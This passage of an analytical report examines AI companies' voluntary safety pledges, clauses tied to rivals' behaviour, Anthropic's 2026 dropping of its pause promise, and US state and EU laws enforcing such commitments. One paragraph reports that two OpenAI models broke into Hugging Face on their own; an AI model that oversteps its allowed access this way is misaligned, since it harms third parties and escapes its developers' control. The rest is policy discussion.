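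Chinese researchers and officials had clearly taken up some of the same ideas as the Seoul signatories, but there is less evidence that Chinese companies had. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai still had not published safety frameworks in mid-2026. The institute attributed Alibaba's and Z.ai's ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. One of its reviewers dismissed the commitments such companies had signed as "generic and used only as a reference".

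### Clauses that depend on rivals

Signatories hoped to influence their rivals, but they also made their own promises depend on what those rivals did. Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that the company widened this exception in October 2024. From then on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

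OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

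The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' existing models. Under the Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, a model crossed the threshold only if it would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so Meta's model would not cross it if a rival had already released one that could do the same. The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors' actions.

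Such clauses could let standards fall without any company making a dramatic change. If every developer may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, eight successive releases could more than double the permitted risk, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.1. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than its rival's would slow this process. If every developer that made this promise kept it, the decline could begin only with a company that had not made it.

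Two arguments support clauses of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. In the two-company race, a conditional promise also restrains the rival over a wider range of risks than an unconditional one, because it removes the rival's hope of winning alone.

For that to work, the rival must know that the signatory will respond, and must prefer a race where both are careful to one where neither is. OpenAI's clause is a weak threat because OpenAI only "may" respond and would first have to investigate. A developer that is well behind might welcome the response if it made the leader look no more trustworthy than its rivals. The clauses seem designed mainly to protect the signatory from being left behind, and only incidentally to discourage racing.

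### The retreat from promises to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep its models' risks acceptably low. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it moved strong protection against theft of model weights by governments from its own promises to its industry recommendations. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, along with a list of safety goals that it does not regard as binding.

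Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if Anthropic paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also said it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and better models had appeared by the time those studies ended. The company added that governments had moved slowly and that no single company could provide some of the security that more powerful models would need. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable states "currently not possible".

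A safeguard that nobody can build is a problem even for a company without rivals. But the old promise would have required Anthropic to stop until somebody could build it, and stopping would hurt Anthropic because it has rivals. Competition therefore probably influenced the decision, but through Anthropic's prediction of what would happen if it paused. In July 2026, Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers carried on, had "not yet arisen".

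Anthropic's policy now contains three promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it still has that lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards and delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will seriously try to copy it, but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic has made no firm promise to pause in a close race if even one competitor is careless, which is when the incentive to cut corners is strongest, though it says it would still strongly consider pausing.

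Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to think it better than the alternatives. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception for rivals already made its promise conditional. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also said that if Anthropic thinks the problem needs collective action, it should campaign harder for regulation.

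Other critics objected to losing the promise itself. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the institute's review panel, said in a statement on its website that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes beyond what Anthropic wrote, but the new policy does allow the company to release a model even after publishing a report that describes a high risk.

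The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Anthropic's decision in February cannot have caused all of these changes, because the OpenAI clause the reviewers criticised dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind had loosened its framework by the end of 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework containing that clause as the foundation of its approach. The timing fits better with the companies having imitated Anthropic's wider exception of October 2024, though they all faced the same competition and could have reached the same idea separately.

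The other companies explained themselves less fully than Anthropic. OpenAI presented its clause as a response to changes in what rivals release. Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for Google DeepMind's changes. However, Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, had suggested no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. The reviewers said Meta had backed away from its earlier promise to pause, but the index does not record a reason from the company.

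The fear of being overtaken that lay behind the retreat came at least as much from signatories of the Seoul pledge who might break it as from companies that had never signed. Anthropic's strongest American competitors, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, all signed at Seoul and so promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous. If Anthropic had trusted them to keep that promise, it would have had less to fear from them during a pause. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, could still have carried on, but they were some way behind.

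By mid-2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Anthropic as a company, had each expressed support for slowing or pausing development under the right conditions. Their support depends on others joining, like the researchers' pledge that takes effect only once enough people sign. Several well-funded developers, in China as well as the United States, would have to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies has promised to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute, they also have not specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

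## When a voluntary promise becomes law for everyone

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because it expected less careful rivals to carry on. A law could partly solve that problem by requiring every developer to take the same precautions, whether or not it had signed a pledge. NIH did something similar when it made the Asilomar rules a condition of its grants, but the leading AI companies do not depend on government funding. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have instead written some of the companies' promises into law.

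### Two arguments about pledges and law

When 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reported. People who expect pledges to lead to laws can argue as follows:

1. Companies that keep a pledge show that a practice is possible and roughly what it costs.
2. Their documents give legislators a list of duties, and wording to copy.
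3. Signatories already pay for the practice, so they gain if the law makes their rivals pay for it too.
4. Legislators therefore meet less resistance, and the resulting law binds companies that never signed.

The opposite argument is that pledges keep strong laws from passing:

1. Legislators have little time and mostly act on problems that nobody seems to be handling.
2. A pledge makes a risk look as if somebody is handling it, so some legislators put off a law.
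3. If they legislate anyway, companies point to what they already do and say that anything more is unproven or too expensive.
4. The law then demands little beyond the pledge, and outsiders have to meet only that low standard.

Both arguments can be true of the same company. Suppose a signatory spends $20 million a year on safety tests and a rival that never signed spends nothing. A law that requires the tests and $2 million of paperwork costs the signatory an extra $2 million and the rival $22 million, so the signatory has good reason to support it. If legislators add $30 million of audits, the signatory's extra cost rises to $32 million, and it may prefer having no law, even though the rival would keep its cost advantage.

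### What the states copied and what they added

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The table compares the three laws with the Seoul commitments.

| | Seoul commitments | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The 20 companies that signed | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California |
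| What they must publish | A safety framework | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus audit reports |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
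| Independent audit | None | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Separate duty to hold back a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No | No | No |
| Start | May 2024, with frameworks due in February 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The legislators openly built on the companies' promises. In the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators find that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding. Legislators in both states treated the uneven results of voluntary promises as a reason to pass a law, the opposite of what the second step of the second argument predicts.

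Most of what a framework must cover comes from Seoul, including danger thresholds, safeguards and protection for unreleased model weights. The requirement to report on each new model resembles the White House promise to publish what models can and cannot do. The computing threshold comes instead from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

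The laws also impose duties that were in neither pledge. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and large ones must regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers. New York and Illinois make large developers file statements naming their main owners. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires yearly audits by a third party with no financial interest in the developer.

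None of the three includes the strongest Seoul promise, which is to hold back a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model.

A company can still make such a promise enforceable by accident, because each law punishes large developers that break their own frameworks. Releasing a model that fails a certain test is a violation if the company's framework rules out such releases, but not if the company wrote only that it "may consider" a delay. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

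A company also doesn't have to put all its promises in the document the law requires. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it revised the voluntary document to drop its promise to pause.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. In the earlier example of two companies racing for a prize, a regulator needed a penalty worth more than half the prize to make safety the better choice. Few companies would change a release date to avoid a $1 million fine, so the state laws will work mainly if companies dislike breaking the law or being caught in a lie.

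### How signatories lobbied

California almost enacted a much stricter law before SB 53. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have imposed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic judged that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. All five companies had signed at Seoul a few months earlier, so signing did not reliably show whether a company wanted its rivals bound by law.

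Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. That objection does not depend on the companies' promises, so the veto is weak evidence that pledges forestall legislation. British ministers came closer to the behaviour the second argument describes. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when the magazine asked when the government would push for mandatory rules, the responsible department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". But a press office's answer does not show that Britain would have legislated without those agreements.

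Campaign groups, not AI companies, sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature. Legislators were already considering SB 1047 three months before the Seoul summit. So even without the pledge, campaigners would probably have sought a law, though perhaps not one built around safety frameworks.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, having earlier published its own proposal for a transparency law covering only the largest developers. OpenAI had advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 grants much less, since it lets a state office accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reports.

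The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, offered both of OpenAI's alternatives and more. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Agreeing to be bound by the European requirements would also have counted as compliance. A company could therefore have gained this protection by publishing documents that many signatories had already promised to publish. SB 315, which the same legislature passed later, does not include this protection.

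New York's law is the best evidence that pledges can limit how strict a law is. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models and required outside evaluations. CSIS reports fierce opposition to the evaluations, and thinks industry opposition probably also explains why states have dropped bans on release. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by Morrison Foerster, describes a later amendment that cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards California's milder law after it passed. It concludes that bills close to industry practice have passed and stricter ones have failed.

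Illinois complicates that conclusion because it restored the audits that California and New York had removed. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic and others about who could be an auditor and how to protect proprietary information. They also delayed some of its duties from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic won these changes to a law that went beyond its Seoul promises, but the audits stayed in. In at least one case, then, a state built on what industry had accepted in California.

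Pledges and laws may be similar partly because they have a common cause. The same few companies, campaign groups and academics advised legislators in several places between 2023 and 2025, and CSIS thinks that company practices and laws developed together. If so, the Seoul pledge influenced the laws less than the matching wording suggests.

### Which duties reach Alibaba

Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, lets anyone download the weights of many of its models. Whether the American laws apply to it depends on three facts.

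The first is computing power. None of the three laws applies to Alibaba unless it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that level in May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI. That list is surely incomplete, because many developers do not disclose how much computing power they use.

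The number of duties that apply under the laws depends on a company's revenue. This includes revenue from affiliated companies, so Alibaba, with its huge online shops, is far above $500 million and would be a large developer.

Finally, Alibaba must have a connection to the state. SB 53 does not limit coverage by where a developer is based, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so putting weights on a download site counts. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states.

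Alibaba had published no framework by mid-2026, so releasing a model above the threshold would require real changes. It must publish a framework and follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model. From January 2027 it must also file statements in New York and Illinois, or pay $1,000 a day in each, about $365,000 a year per state. From 2028 it must pay for an Illinois audit.

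The duty to report incidents would achieve less, because a developer that gives away the weights usually cannot see what people do with them. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts running only when the developer discovers the incident. None of the laws would stop Alibaba from releasing the weights.

A smaller foreign developer would face even fewer constraints. DeepSeek is private and does not publish its revenue. If it and its affiliates earned under $500 million, it would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about a model above the threshold, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. The fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so in that case a state could not use them if DeepSeek ignored its remaining duties.

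Enforcement also depends on what a company could lose. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it sells cloud services in the United States, so an American judgment against it would matter. A developer with no American staff, assets or customers could ignore one much more easily.

### Refusing the European code

The European Union's AI Act binds providers of general-purpose AI models directly. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act leaves the details open, so 13 independent experts completed a code of practice in 2025 that describes how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

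Companies may refuse to sign the code, but they must still obey the act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The Commission's list of full signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but none of the large Chinese developers.

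Signing the code has some practical benefits. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that companies that decline lose the legal certainty that signatories get. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. These benefits put pressure on companies, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company can resist it.

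*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The rules cover providers outside Europe if they supply the European market, so Alibaba would have to comply there as well. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one.

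The Commission has begun to use these powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), so signing the code has not spared them scrutiny. But the Commission's capacity is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

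Europe also requires reports of less extreme events. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The American laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They would probably not require a report of a break-in that hurt nobody and did less damage than that, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

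Negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the companies' promises did not create these European duties. But the promises may have helped fill in the details. CSIS cites an Oxford study that found that the code's measures closely match what companies had already written in their frameworks. Industry resisted the code's rule on outside evaluators, and the final version lets a company skip them if its model resembles one already judged safe or if the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

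### Proposals to override the states

A federal law could replace the state rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year halt to state AI laws, then dropped it. That December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot repeal state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them.

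Signatories disagreed about this too. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government give AI companies relief from state laws if they voluntarily partnered with it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year halt. OpenAI's proposal is among the clearest evidence for the argument that pledges forestall law.

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House briefly explored having the government review the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had. The companies' willingness may have made a compulsory review seem unnecessary, but the administration opposed regulation anyway.

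On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and impose similar federal duties. Non-signatories such as Alibaba would then have these duties throughout the country. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, non-signatories would have no such duties in the United States, and signatories would be bound only by their promises.

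### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

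No law backs these promises, so Google and Meta gave up little by refusing, apart from some goodwill in Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic promised little new, since they had already signed the European code, which sets rules on outside evaluation and deadlines for reporting incidents.

The six governments could still write the promises into law, as three American states did with safety frameworks. Until they do, the rules that apply to Google and Meta in Paris are those of the AI Act, which requires both companies to report serious incidents involving their most powerful models.
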